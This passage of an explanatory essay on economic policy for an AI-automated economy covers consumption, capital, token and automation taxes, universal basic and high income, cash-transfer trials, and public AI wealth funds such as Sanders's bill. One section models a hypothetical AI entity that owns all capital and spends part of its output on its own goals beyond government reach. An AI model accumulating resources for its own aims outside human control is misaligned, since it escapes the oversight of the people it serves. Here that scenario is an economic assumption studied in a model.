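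The argument becomes more extreme when there are no wages. Suppose a country of 100 people consumes £10 million of goods a year at pre-tax prices. Ten of them own all the machines in equal shares, and the other 90 have no income of their own. The state pays out the tax revenue equally, and the owners invest as much as before.

| Consumption tax | Goods for each of the 90 | Goods for each of the 10 owners |
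| --- | --- | --- |
| None | £0 | £1 million |
| 25% | £20,000 | £820,000 |
| 100% | £50,000 | £550,000 |
| 900% | £90,000 | £190,000 |

With higher rates, the government could bring everyone as close to £100,000 as it wanted. In the model this does not reduce growth, because the tax doesn't discourage saving and there is no longer any paid work for it to affect.

A real 900 per cent tax would raise the price of a £10 shirt to £100, and many people would buy shirts on the black market or sew their own. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, the tax makes a dishwasher more expensive but does not apply to the time someone spends washing up by hand. Such distortions grow roughly with the square of the rate, so doubling the rate about quadruples them. One remedy is to tax goods used in time-consuming activities more heavily, which might mean a higher rate on washing-up liquid than on dishwashers.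 Once the consumption tax is as high as is practical, Korinek and Lockwood would add some tax on the normal return to capital.

Replacing today's taxes would take a much lower rate. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States could raise all its present revenue from a 37.5 per cent consumption tax. Many countries could expand their existing value-added tax (VAT).

Poor people spend more of their income than rich people do, so a consumption tax on its own takes a larger share of poor people's income. Equal payments from the revenue can more than make up for this, as they do in the table. Growiec and colleagues still find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a tax aimed at capital, because the consumption tax falls on every kind of income alike.

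### Taxing capital that AI systems control

A consumption tax can't reach income that nobody spends on consumption. Much income could go untaxed this way if AI systems controlled most capital and used it to build more AI, or if a few human owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested nearly all their profits. Korinek and Lockwood represent both cases with a single AI entity that owns all the capital, while people live entirely on what the government collects from that entity.

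Each year has three steps:

1. The entity starts with capital K and ends up with AK, which includes the machines that haven't worn out.
2. It spends a share 1 − γ on its own goals, which the government can't tax, and γAK is left.
3. The government takes a share τ of what is left for people to consume. The rest is next year's capital.

A higher τ gives people more now but slows the growth of everything they could receive later. If capital starts at K₀, consumption after n years is:

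τγAK₀ × [(1 − τ)γA]ⁿ

The model measures people's well-being in each year by the logarithm of their consumption. It multiplies the figure for year n by βⁿ, where β is the discount factor. If β is 0.96, well-being next year counts for 96 per cent as much as well-being this year. Adding up all the years and keeping only the terms that contain τ gives:

ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)²

This is highest when (1 − τ)(1 − β) = βτ, which simplifies to τ = 1 − β. The best rate is therefore 4 per cent.

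A and γ have dropped out, so the rate doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or how much it spends on its own goals. When capital grows faster, leaving it alone brings a bigger reward, but people in the future will also be richer and need the extra less. These two effects exactly cancel because utility is logarithmic.

Korinek and Lockwood also give a more general formula:

τ = 1 − β^σ × (γA)^(σ − 1)

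Here σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and the logarithm corresponds to σ = 1. The paper treats values below 1 as more realistic. If σ is 0.5 and capital would grow by 20 per cent a year without the tax, the best rate is about 11 per cent, because people would rather consume more now than leave so much to richer descendants.

Both taxes apply to the whole stock of capital, not just to profit, so each takes a share of profit much higher than its rate. If £100 of capital becomes £120, a 4 per cent tax takes £4.80, or 24 per cent of the gain. The 11 per cent tax takes about £12.70, or 63 per cent of it. Capital then grows by about 15 per cent a year under the lower tax and 7 per cent under the higher one, so after about 14 years the lower tax pays people more each year.

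The model's biggest assumption is that a government could make such an entity pay the tax. The model also assumes that the entity never responds to a higher tax by spending more on its own goals, and it gives no weight to the entity's satisfaction. The best rate could be quite different under other assumptions, so I would not treat 4 per cent as a policy target.

A tax on AI capital could use existing corporation tax as its legal basis, since corporation tax already applies to entities that aren't people. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the normal return on capital, and the new tax would have to reach that return.

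### The case for taxing large fortunes

In a January 2026 addition, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax is efficient once production no longer needs labour, but object that it doesn't stop ownership from concentrating. Families that reinvest everything pay no consumption tax, so a rich family's fortune earning 7 per cent a year still grows faster than a poorer family's earning 5 per cent. A yearly wealth tax of about 1.9 per cent on the richer family alone would make the two fortunes grow at the same rate.

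Korinek and Lockwood's model leaves out this gap because it measures well-being by consumption, which unspent wealth doesn't affect. Trammell and Patel worry about the power that comes with owning capital. They think spreading that power is presumably the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy, since the state could otherwise own everything and share out the returns. They therefore want a tax that takes a larger proportion of larger fortunes. A progressive consumption tax would have much the same effect, but rich people could put off spending in the hope that a later government would cut the rate.

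A capital tax would slow growth more than it would today, because an economy in which robots build robots grows only as fast as its owners reinvest. If the state took 2 per cent of all capital each year and people consumed the revenue, the capital stock after 30 years would be about 45 per cent smaller than without the tax. Trammell and Patel would rely especially on taxing large inheritances, which probably does less to discourage saving. People seem to care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live to use. Owners might also move their capital abroad, so the tax would need international agreement.

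The two proposals overlap. Korinek and Lockwood's second stage can begin when a few people who already have everything they want own nearly all the capital, and Trammell and Patel expect a flat consumption tax to lead to that kind of concentration. If they are right, a country that relied on consumption taxes would eventually need a capital tax, and would have to impose it on owners who had spent decades gaining influence. That is a good reason to start taxing large fortunes early, even if doing so slows growth somewhat.

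### Chips, robots, energy and land

Most of the taxes politicians are discussing are narrower. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American local, state and federal governments, from water fees for data centres to a tax on robotaxis. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) names Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading proponent of taxing the industry. Some proposals would tax the energy data centres use, and others would tax tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend the revenue on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

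Korinek and Lockwood treat a yearly charge on each chip or robot as a tax on capital. They would keep it mainly for the second stage because it makes companies buy fewer chips and robots. They treat a tax on robot services that households buy, such as home cleaning, as a consumption tax, which suits the first stage.

Energy taxes are easy to collect because meters already measure electricity use. They also encourage efficiency and can charge companies for pollution. But they wouldn't raise much. A tax of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour on the 950 TWh that the IEA projects data centres will use in 2030 would bring in $47.5 billion worldwide, about a twentieth of what companies already invest in AI each year. The tax would also raise less from each task as models became more efficient.

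The supply of land is fixed, so taxing it does little harm. If the state taxed the rent from the hundred shore plots, the landowner would have less money, but there would still be a hundred plots, and nobody could move them abroad. Korinek and Lockwood suggest similar taxes on radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and unique datasets. They warn against taxing things whose supply only looks fixed, since people find more deposits when searching is profitable.

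A tax on land and other natural resources is limited by how little they earn. Trammell and Patel put their share at about 5 per cent of world income, or more if it includes urban land. The tax can't take more than the whole rent, because then nobody would want to own the land. Revenue of 5 per cent of output would replace only a fifth of what American governments collect now. Natural resources' share of income might approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world, but that could take a long time.

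Monopoly profits are also rent, and AI companies might make a lot of them. A cash-flow tax can collect part of this rent without lowering the normal rate of return. Companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but can't deduct interest. At a rate of 50 per cent, a company that spends £100 on chips saves £50 in tax, so it has invested only £50 of its own money. If the chips bring in £106 a year later, the company keeps £53, which is still a 6 per cent return. If they bring in £150, the state collects £75 in return for the £50 it gave up. For this to work, the state must also share the losses when investments fail, and officials may struggle to tell rent from a fair reward for taking risks.

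Growiec and colleagues compare how the taxes affect income inequality in the long run, assuming that AI can do all essential work and that the state pays out the revenue equally.

| Tax | Effect on income inequality | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital, including chips and robots | Clear reduction | Discourages investment |
| Energy or land | Weaker or less certain reduction | Small tax base at present |
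| Consumption | Weaker or less certain reduction | Misses income that owners reinvest |
| Tokens | No lasting reduction | Software's share of income fades |

In their model, the variance of incomes ends up proportional to (1 − τ)², where τ is the capital tax rate. A 50 per cent tax would therefore cut the variance to a quarter of what it would be without the tax, as long as the payments kept pace with capital income.

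### Whether a token tax would last

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, are more hopeful about token taxes. They propose a percentage tax on what customers pay for tokens, so a 10 per cent tax would add 10 cents to a $1 bill. The government of the country where the customer lives would collect it, even if the model ran elsewhere.

The cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's token count against its own records. If that method failed, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues rate the tax as highly auditable, but say that the first two methods are still unsolved research problems. A developer could hide tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers, or claim to have run a cheaper model. A company that runs a free model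 on its own chips doesn't buy tokens, so catching it might require an international register of advanced chips.

The rate is a problem too. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg suggests a 10 per cent surcharge, to roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes. But the same rate raises less revenue if the tokens cost less than the wages they replace. If AI does a £50,000 job with £2,000 of tokens, the token tax raises £200, whereas a 10 per cent payroll tax would have raised £5,000. Replacing the lost revenue would take a rate of 250 per cent, and the rate would have to rise whenever tokens became cheaper.

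Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations, because if a model needed half the computing to write the same 1,000 tokens, an operations tax would raise half as much and a token tax would raise the same amount. This holds for a fixed charge per token, but their tax is a percentage of the bill, so its revenue would also halve if competition led providers to pass the saving on to customers.

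Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when people buy them for their own use. If a bakery uses AI for its accounts, a token tax might push it towards a more expensive method, while a consumption tax on bread already covers the AI's contribution. Irwin and colleagues agree, and would exempt a chatbot that one business sells to another. But they also want to stop the tax system from favouring AI over workers, and this exemption makes that harder, because a company that replaces its accountants with AI is a business user and wouldn't pay the tax.

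Growiec and colleagues disagree with Irwin and colleagues about whether spending on tokens will keep up with the rest of the economy. Irwin and colleagues consider only the first stage and treat tokens as a fairly stable measure of the work that AI displaces. Growiec and colleagues look further ahead, to a time when software is so abundant that it earns almost nothing and the owners of scarce chips and robots collect the income. They accept that a token tax could help in the short run, perhaps even more than a capital tax, because AI ownership is so concentrated.

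Growiec and colleagues' long-run result depends on treating the token tax as a tax on software alone. In practice, the price of tokens also covers chips and power. If those costs make up 80p of every £1, competition could eliminate the 20p that goes to software and still leave 80p to tax. Revenue from a token tax would therefore probably fade less than they find. The tax would still miss income from robots and factories, which a general capital tax would cover.

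### A tax on each automated task

Some taxes are meant to change how much companies automate as well as raise money. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing companies can automate so much that both workers and owners lose, because laid-off workers spend less and most of the lost sales fall on other companies.

One of their numerical cases, converted into pounds, has seven identical firms. A worker costs £100 per task and AI costs £30, so automating a task saves £70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay and would have spent half of the other £70 on the sector's products, so the sector loses £35 in sales. The firm that automated the task bears only a seventh of that, or £5. Each further task is also harder to hand over to AI, and this extra cost rises steadily from zero for the first task to £100 for the last. The firm stops when the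 extra cost equals its saving minus its own lost sales:

share of tasks automated = (70 − 5)/100 = 65%

If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole £35:

share of tasks automated = (70 − 35)/100 = 35%

Averaged over all its tasks, each firm's profit is about £6.10 per task higher at 35 per cent than with no automation, but only about £1.60 higher at 65 per cent. An agreement to stop at 35 per cent wouldn't hold, because each firm gains by automating more whatever the others do. The gap widens with more firms, since each bears less of the harm it causes.

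Equal cash payments to everyone don't change a firm's decision to automate, because they raise its sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. Payments that go only to laid-off workers do help, because they replace some of the lost spending. A profit tax doesn't change the decision either. If automating a task adds £10 to profit, a 50 per cent tax reduces the gain to £5, and the firm still goes ahead. Retraining and sharing profits with workers narrow the gap but generally don't close it.

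A tax on each automated task can close it. The right rate equals the sales that other firms lose, which is £30 here:

share of tasks automated = (70 − 30 − 5)/100 = 35%

The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If laid-off workers then recovered 60 per cent of their pay, the lost sales would fall to £20 per task and the tax to about £17. Tax officials would need to know how much each firm had automated, which they might estimate from payroll and purchasing records.

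The model covers one sector and one period. In the basic version, wages are fixed, AI produces no more per task than a worker, and owners spend none of their profits in the sector. Changing the last assumption makes little difference, since firms would still automate about 61 per cent of tasks if owners spent half their profits there. The result depends much more on what happens to laid-off workers. If they found equally well-paid work, firms would automate the right amount, and if they found better-paid work, firms would automate too little and should get a subsidy.

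A more serious weakness is that the model measures gains and losses in money. In the basic version, when spending falls, output stays the same and prices drop, which hurts sellers but helps buyers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their measure understates the benefit to consumers when AI also raises output. They say the clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits during mass layoffs. American profits have been growing much faster than pay, so there is little sign of the trap so far.

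Korinek and Lockwood advise against this tax in the first stage because it makes production more expensive. They allow an exception, based on work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, when redistribution is costly. In that case, taxing machines that replace workers can steer companies towards technology that makes workers more productive. That stops working once human labour has lost most of its value. A tax on automated tasks therefore makes most sense during the transition, while there are still many jobs to lose. It would be a poor way to share the output afterwards, because its rate depends on the wages people lose and wouldn't rise with what the machines produce.

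## Paying everyone cash: universal basic and universal high income

The simplest way to share out tax revenue is a universal basic income (UBI), a cash payment to everyone. People keep the payment if they take a job. Someone with no other income still receives it, so it sets the lowest income anyone can have.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

About 343 million people live in the United States, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) puts American output at $29.35 trillion in late 2024. If output has since grown by about 6 per cent a year, including inflation, it is now about $33 trillion. The payments would take 12.5 per cent of that, or half of what American governments collect in taxes. Paying only adults would cost about $3.1 trillion. If output grew fivefold and the population stayed the same,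 paying everyone would take 2.5 per cent of output.

The full cost overstates how much money would move from some people to others, because most people would get some of their tax back. Output is about $96,000 per person. Suppose a flat tax of 12.5 per cent on all income funds a payment of $12,000 to each person. Someone with an income of $20,000 pays $2,500 in tax and ends up $9,500 better off. Someone on $96,000 pays $12,000 and gets it all back, and someone on $500,000 ends up $50,500 worse off.

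Much lower estimates usually count only this net transfer. Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, says that a UBI just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 per cent of output. Split equally among the population, that is about $2,600 a person each year, which is too little to live on, so the figure must exclude the money people would pay in tax and get straight back.

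### Whether equal payments reduce inequality

Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by dividing each income by the average, and on that measure an equal payment to everyone reduces inequality. They nevertheless argue that a UBI alone leaves inequality unchanged, because adding the same sum to every income doesn't alter the gaps between incomes.

If a worker with an income of £10,000 and an owner with £90,000 each receive another £50,000 from outside, the gap between them is still £80,000, but the owner now has 2.3 times as much as the worker instead of nine times. The variance of their relative incomes falls by three-quarters. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although Growiec and colleagues expect it to change only slightly.

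They are right that the funding matters. In the last three rows of the table below, the state taxes the two people and divides the revenue equally between them.

| Source of the money | Worker | Owner | Owner's income / worker's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No payment | £10,000 | £90,000 | 9 |
| £50,000 each from outside | £60,000 | £140,000 | 2.3 |
| 50% tax on all income | £30,000 | £70,000 | 2.3 |
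| 50% tax on capital income only | £32,500 | £67,500 | 2.1 |
| 50% tax on wages only | £7,500 | £92,500 | 12.3 |

With the wage tax, half of what the worker pays goes to the owner, so a universal payment can make inequality worse.

### Keeping the payment in step with growth

A payment that never changed would soon matter very little in a fast-growing economy. Suppose output per person grows fivefold, prices double, and capital's share of income rises from 40 to 90 per cent. A payment that starts at $12,000 a year could end up at any of these levels, depending on the rule for raising it:

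| What the payment follows | Payment in today's money | Share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (fixed in dollars) | $6,000 | 1.25% |
| Prices | $12,000 | 2.5% |
| Output | $60,000 | 12.5% |
| Capital income | $135,000 | 28% |

Indexing the payment to prices preserves its overall purchasing power but gives recipients none of the growth. If machine-made goods became much cheaper while land became more expensive, the overall price index could fall, and the payment would fall with it even as rents rose.

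A payment tied to output stays at the same share of the economy, but that share may no longer be enough once wages shrink. In the example, someone who earns the average wage and owns no capital starts with 72.5 per cent of average income, including the payment and ignoring taxes. That falls to 22.5 per cent if the payment is tied to output and to about 38 per cent if it is tied to capital income.

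Growiec and colleagues therefore want to link the payment to capital income and fund it from a tax on capital, so that the payment and the revenue grow together. They expect owners of capital to oppose the link. Capital income is also erratic. American corporate profits rose by $74 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $384 billion in the second and $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Basing the payment on average capital income over several years would make it steadier but slower to rise in a boom.

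Sam Altman has moved away from fixed payments. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he said in May 2026 that such payments would not be enough on their own, and that he now favours giving people a stake in what AI produces.

### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk wants payments large enough to make everyone well off. On 17 April 2026 he wrote that "universal high income", paid through cheques from the federal government, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He argued that this would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would raise output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply" (The Washington Times, 2026). *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) reports that in June he proposed that the Treasury pay Americans directly, and repeated his argument about inflation.

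Musk repeated the forecast at the White House on 29 September. Hilotin's *Elon Musk* reports him saying that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present, including himself, could get. When someone on X asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk replied that anyone who wanted one could have it, because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher", as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*. Robots could build everyone a bigger flat, but a penthouse occupies the top floor, so giving one to every household would take one building per household.

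Widerquist, who has campaigned for basic income for decades, calls universal high income little more than a new name for a generous UBI. That seems right, since the two differ only in the size of the payment. Paying every American $10,000 a month would take 125 per cent of today's output, which is impossible at any tax rate. If output per person grew tenfold, it would take 12.5 per cent, the same share as $1,000 a month takes now. A high income for everyone therefore depends on output growing and on the payment growing with it.

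### When new money would raise prices

The April post compares output with the money supply and doesn't mention taxes, which suggests that the government would create at least some of the money. Whether that causes inflation depends on a simple relation:

money supply × times each dollar is spent in a year = price level × output

If people keep spending each dollar as often as they do now, prices stay level as long as money and output grow at the same rate. Suppose the money supply equals 70 per cent of a year's output, roughly the American ratio. Creating new money worth 12.5 per cent of output, enough to pay each person $1,000 a month, would then increase the money supply by about 18 per cent a year (12.5/70). To keep prices level, output would also have to grow by about 18 per cent. If it grew by 4.3 per cent, prices would rise by about 13 per cent.

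The same relation gives the largest monthly payment that new money could fund without inflation:

| Growth of output per year | New money as a share of output | Monthly payment per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.4% | $110 |
| 4.3% | 3% | $240 |
| 18% | 12.6% | $1,000 |
| 100% | 70% | $5,600 |

So Musk could be right during an industrial explosion like the one Davidson and Hadshar describe, with output doubling every year or two. Once growth slowed, there would be less room for new money. Even with growth of only 2 per cent a year, though, new money could pay everyone about $11,000 a month in today's terms if output had already grown a hundredfold. But that would be only 1.4 per cent of output, and the owners of machines would be far richer than everyone else.

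These are upper limits. Commercial banks also create money when they lend, so the government could create the full amount itself only by restricting their lending. And if people came to expect inflation, they would spend their money faster, which would push prices up further.

How fast prices rise depends on whether output keeps pace with spending, as recent American figures show. In the second quarter of 2026 total spending rose at an annual rate of 8.0 per cent, but output rose by only 1.5 per cent on the Bureau of Economic Analysis's estimate at the time (later raised to 2.2), and consumer prices rose by 5.3 per cent. In the third quarter spending rose by 6.2 per cent and output by 4.3, and consumer prices rose by only 2.1 per cent. There were no universal cash payments in either quarter, but the same arithmetic would apply if there were.

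Payments could also begin years before robots are able to increase production. Some economists quoted in International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* warn that energy demand and supply bottlenecks could raise prices in the near term, even if AI lowers some of them. Total output can also rise without any increase in the goods that recipients buy. If output doubles because factories make twice as many chips and robots, the supply of food and housing stays the same, and cheques spent on them will raise their prices.

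Widerquist accepts that Musk's prediction could come true but calls it wishful thinking to rely on it to fund payments year after year. He expects the government would have to restrain spending by richer people, and thinks taxes are the best way to do it. On that view, new money could pay for the first cheques, but how large the payments could be without causing inflation would still depend on taxes.

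### Paying from taxes on AI

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports long-term income payments if AI displaces many workers and permanently lowers the demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains could then fund a universal basic income. Amodei would first try to slow job losses, for example with tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs and with insurance that tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs. The essay does not specify a tax rate or the size of the payment.

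Nayebi tries to calculate how good AI must become before such taxes could fund a large payment. The target is 11 per cent of output, about enough to give every American adult $1,000 a month. In the model, machines can do a fixed share of tasks, no new kinds of work appear, and AI makes machines more productive at the tasks they can do. The required productivity, relative to automation before AI, can be written as:

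γ* = (1/α) × [b/(Θ(1 − c))]^σ × (Aκ)^(1 − σ)

The central case uses these values:

- b is the payment as a share of output, 0.11.
- Θ is the share of AI's capital income that the state captures. Nayebi uses 0.145, from the effective rate of American federal corporation tax.
- c is the share lost to operating costs, 0.6, based on an estimate of OpenAI's profit margin.
- α is the share of tasks that machines can do, 0.42, from a forecast by employers.
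- σ is how easily one task can substitute for another, 0.66.
- κ is the capital stock divided by a year's output, about 3.3, and A is an index of general productivity, about 1.08.

The term in square brackets comes to 1.9, and γ* comes to 5.6. AI would therefore have to make automated work between five and six times as productive as before. Nayebi calculates that this could happen by about 2028 if AI's productivity doubles every year, or by 2052 if it doubles every ten years.

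However, the central case can't fund a payment of 11 per cent of output. The state captures 14.5 per cent of the 40 per cent of capital income left after costs, or 5.8 cents of each dollar of capital income. The payment would therefore require capital income equal to 190 per cent of output. Even if all income went to capital, the state could pay out at most 5.8 per cent of output, however productive AI became.

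The table changes one assumption at a time. A case is possible only if the last column is below 100 per cent.

| Assumption changed | AI productivity needed | Capital income needed, as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (central case) | 5.6 times | 190% |
| Operating costs of 75% | 7.6 times | 303% |
| Operating costs of 20% | 3.5 times | 95% |
| Machines can do half of all tasks | 4.7 times | 190% |
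| State captures a third | 3.2 times | 83% |
| Payment of 5% of output | 3.3 times | 86% |

The threshold is most sensitive to a given percentage change in the share of tasks that machines can do. But the share the state captures after costs matters more, because it determines whether the state can fund the payment at all. If costs stay at 60 per cent and capital receives 60 per cent of income, the state would have to capture about 46 per cent of the remainder after costs. The 60 per cent cost figure is probably too high for a whole economy, since much of what OpenAI spends on chips and power becomes income for other companies, which the state can also tax.

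Nayebi also finds that a monopoly would lower the threshold, because it would leave more profit to tax, but does not recommend one. The paper's main policy conclusion still holds despite the problem with the central case. A government that wants to fund a large payment gains more by raising its effective share of AI income to about a third than by waiting for better AI.

### What the cash trials found

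No country has a permanent UBI, so the evidence comes from trials. Growiec and colleagues conclude that these generally show little reduction in work, along with better well-being and more secure incomes. The four best-known recent trials differ considerably in whom they paid and how much.

| Trial | Who received money | Payment | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenResearch, United States | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years |
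| Germany | Just over 100 people living alone | €1,200 a month | 3 years |
| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month | 2 years |
| GiveDirectly, Kenya | Adults in nearly 200 villages | About $22 a month, or a lump sum of about $500 | Monthly payments for 2 or 12 years |

The fall in work was clearest in the American trial. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that got $50 a month, and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. They spent more on food and rent and gave more help to other people. Their stress and mental health improved at first, but these improvements had faded by the second year.

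Bernhard and colleagues, who reported the German results in 2025, found no such fall in work. Recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, saved more and were more satisfied with their lives. The sample was small and included only people aged 21 to 40 on middle incomes, so it provides little evidence about parents or the poor.

In Finland, recipients kept the payment if they found a job, whereas ordinary unemployment benefit shrinks as earnings rise. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had tightened the rules for other unemployed people that year, so the payment may not explain the whole difference. Recipients also reported better well-being. In Kenya, the total amount of work had not fallen after about two years. People moved from paid jobs into their own businesses, especially where they had received a lump sum or expected the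 payments to last twelve years.

None of these trials needed a new tax, because donors funded those in the United States, Germany and Kenya, and the Finnish government paid only 2,000 people. The American payments cost about $12 million a year, less than a millionth of national output. A national scheme would need taxes of about 12.5 per cent of output, and those taxes would also change behaviour. Under the flat tax described earlier, someone on $96,000 would break even but keep 12.5 cents less of each extra dollar earned, and might work less as a result. The trials couldn't measure that response because they only handed out money.

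A small trial also can't show what happens to prices and wages when everyone gets the money. A thousand people scattered across two states don't push up rents, and their employers don't have to raise pay to keep them. The Kenyan trial could pick up effects on local shops and wages because it paid every adult in a village. But the money came from abroad, so the villages could buy more from elsewhere without anyone in Kenya having to spend less.

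The trials may also understate how much a permanent UBI would reduce work, because few people would give up a career for a payment that stops after three years. A drop in work would be a serious problem while the economy still needed most people's labour, because it would shrink the output that pays for the scheme. The drop would hardly matter if machines did nearly all the work.

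## Giving everyone a share: public wealth funds and universal basic capital

A cash payment funded by taxes lasts only as long as the government keeps collecting the tax and approving the payment. Some politicians and AI companies would instead give the public a share in the companies, so that people receive part of the profits as owners.

The state can hold company shares through a sovereign wealth fund, or each citizen can own some directly, an arrangement called universal basic capital. Suppose a country of 1,000 people has a company with a million shares that each pay a dividend of £1 a year. If a state fund holds half the shares, it receives £500,000 a year, which the state can use to send everyone £500 or to fund hospitals. If each citizen holds 500 shares instead, everyone gets £500 directly from the company, and the government can't redirect the money without taking or taxing it.

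### Alaska and Norway

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests them in shares, bonds and property. The state paid each resident a dividend of $3,284 in 2022 but only $1,000 in 2025, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders for a similar fund that would hold shares in AI companies.

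The fund holds over $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. That is about $120,000 for each Alaskan. State law lets the legislature draw 5 per cent a year of the fund's average value over five earlier years. Paying out the full draw would give each Alaskan about $6,000, roughly six times the 2025 dividend. The legislature sets the dividend each year and spends the rest of the draw on public services. Alaska has no state income tax, so a bigger dividend usually means less money for schools and roads.

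Norway's oil fund, established in 1990, is much larger. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, puts it at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. Norway's budget rule lets the government spend about 3 per cent of the fund in an average year, roughly the fund's expected return after inflation. That comes to about $11,700 per citizen, which people receive as public services and lower taxes rather than as cheques.

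Norway's and Alaska's funds both turned oil income into a broad mix of investments, which made their owners less dependent on one industry. A fund of AI shares would make its owners more dependent on one industry, and it would have to get the shares from someone. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who objects that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

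### From Altman's yearly levy to OpenAI's offer

In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed an annual levy of 2.5 per cent on the market value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of private land, paid in cash. Both would go into an "American Equity Fund", which would distribute the cash and shares equally among all adults. American companies were worth about $50 trillion at the time and private land about $30 trillion, and Altman assumed that both would roughly double in ten years. A levy of 2.5 per cent on $160 trillion would raise $4 trillion a year, or $16,000 for each of 250 million adults. Altman estimated about $13,500, because the levy would lower the value of the companies and land.

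If a company always paid in new shares, its original owners' stake would shrink by 2.5 per cent a year and fall to half its initial size after about 27 years.

OpenAI returned to the idea of public ownership in a policy paper on 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The paper proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. The fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and pass the returns on to households (Deutscher, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

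Tom's Hardware reported that by July OpenAI had floated giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) describes the talks as very preliminary and adds that OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give up a similar stake. Congress would have to create the fund first. The offer may no longer stand, since *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) cites a later report that Altman had denied such a plan in private.

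Donald Trump likes the general idea. In June he said that "pieces could be given to the American public", and his vice president said he preferred shares to cash payouts. His government already owns 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, after converting grants into shares in August 2025. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reports that officials discussed putting AI shares in a sovereign wealth fund or in "Trump Accounts", personal investment accounts for children. Trump said "I might" when an interviewer asked him in October whether he would take a stake in AI companies. The talks don't seem to have produced a plan since then.

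### Sanders's 50 per cent stake

Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June 2026. He argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, so the public should own part of the result. That is a reasonable argument for a public share, but it isn't a reason to set the share at half.

Under Bernie Sanders's AI tax plan, each company covered would pay a one-time tax by issuing new shares until the government held 50 per cent of the total. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, according to the American Action Forum's critical analysis, *An End to AI Competition?* The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or AI models that took at least 10^25 operations to train. These companies would probably include Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft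 and SpaceX, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the government would take half of that part only. Axios doubts that a large technology company could distinguish its AI business from the rest. Even if it could, 90 days would be very little time for a company like Amazon to separate its data centres from its retail operations.

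Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would pick them from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would cast the fund's votes and send representatives to each company's board. These representatives would promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even at the shareholders' expense. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need support from some private shareholders to pass anything.

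The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it and had not advanced by August, according to BillTrack50. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Unless it passes, it will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

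### What a fund could pay each person

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5 per cent a year would give everyone more than $1,000. The division is right:

$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 343 million people = about $1,020 a year

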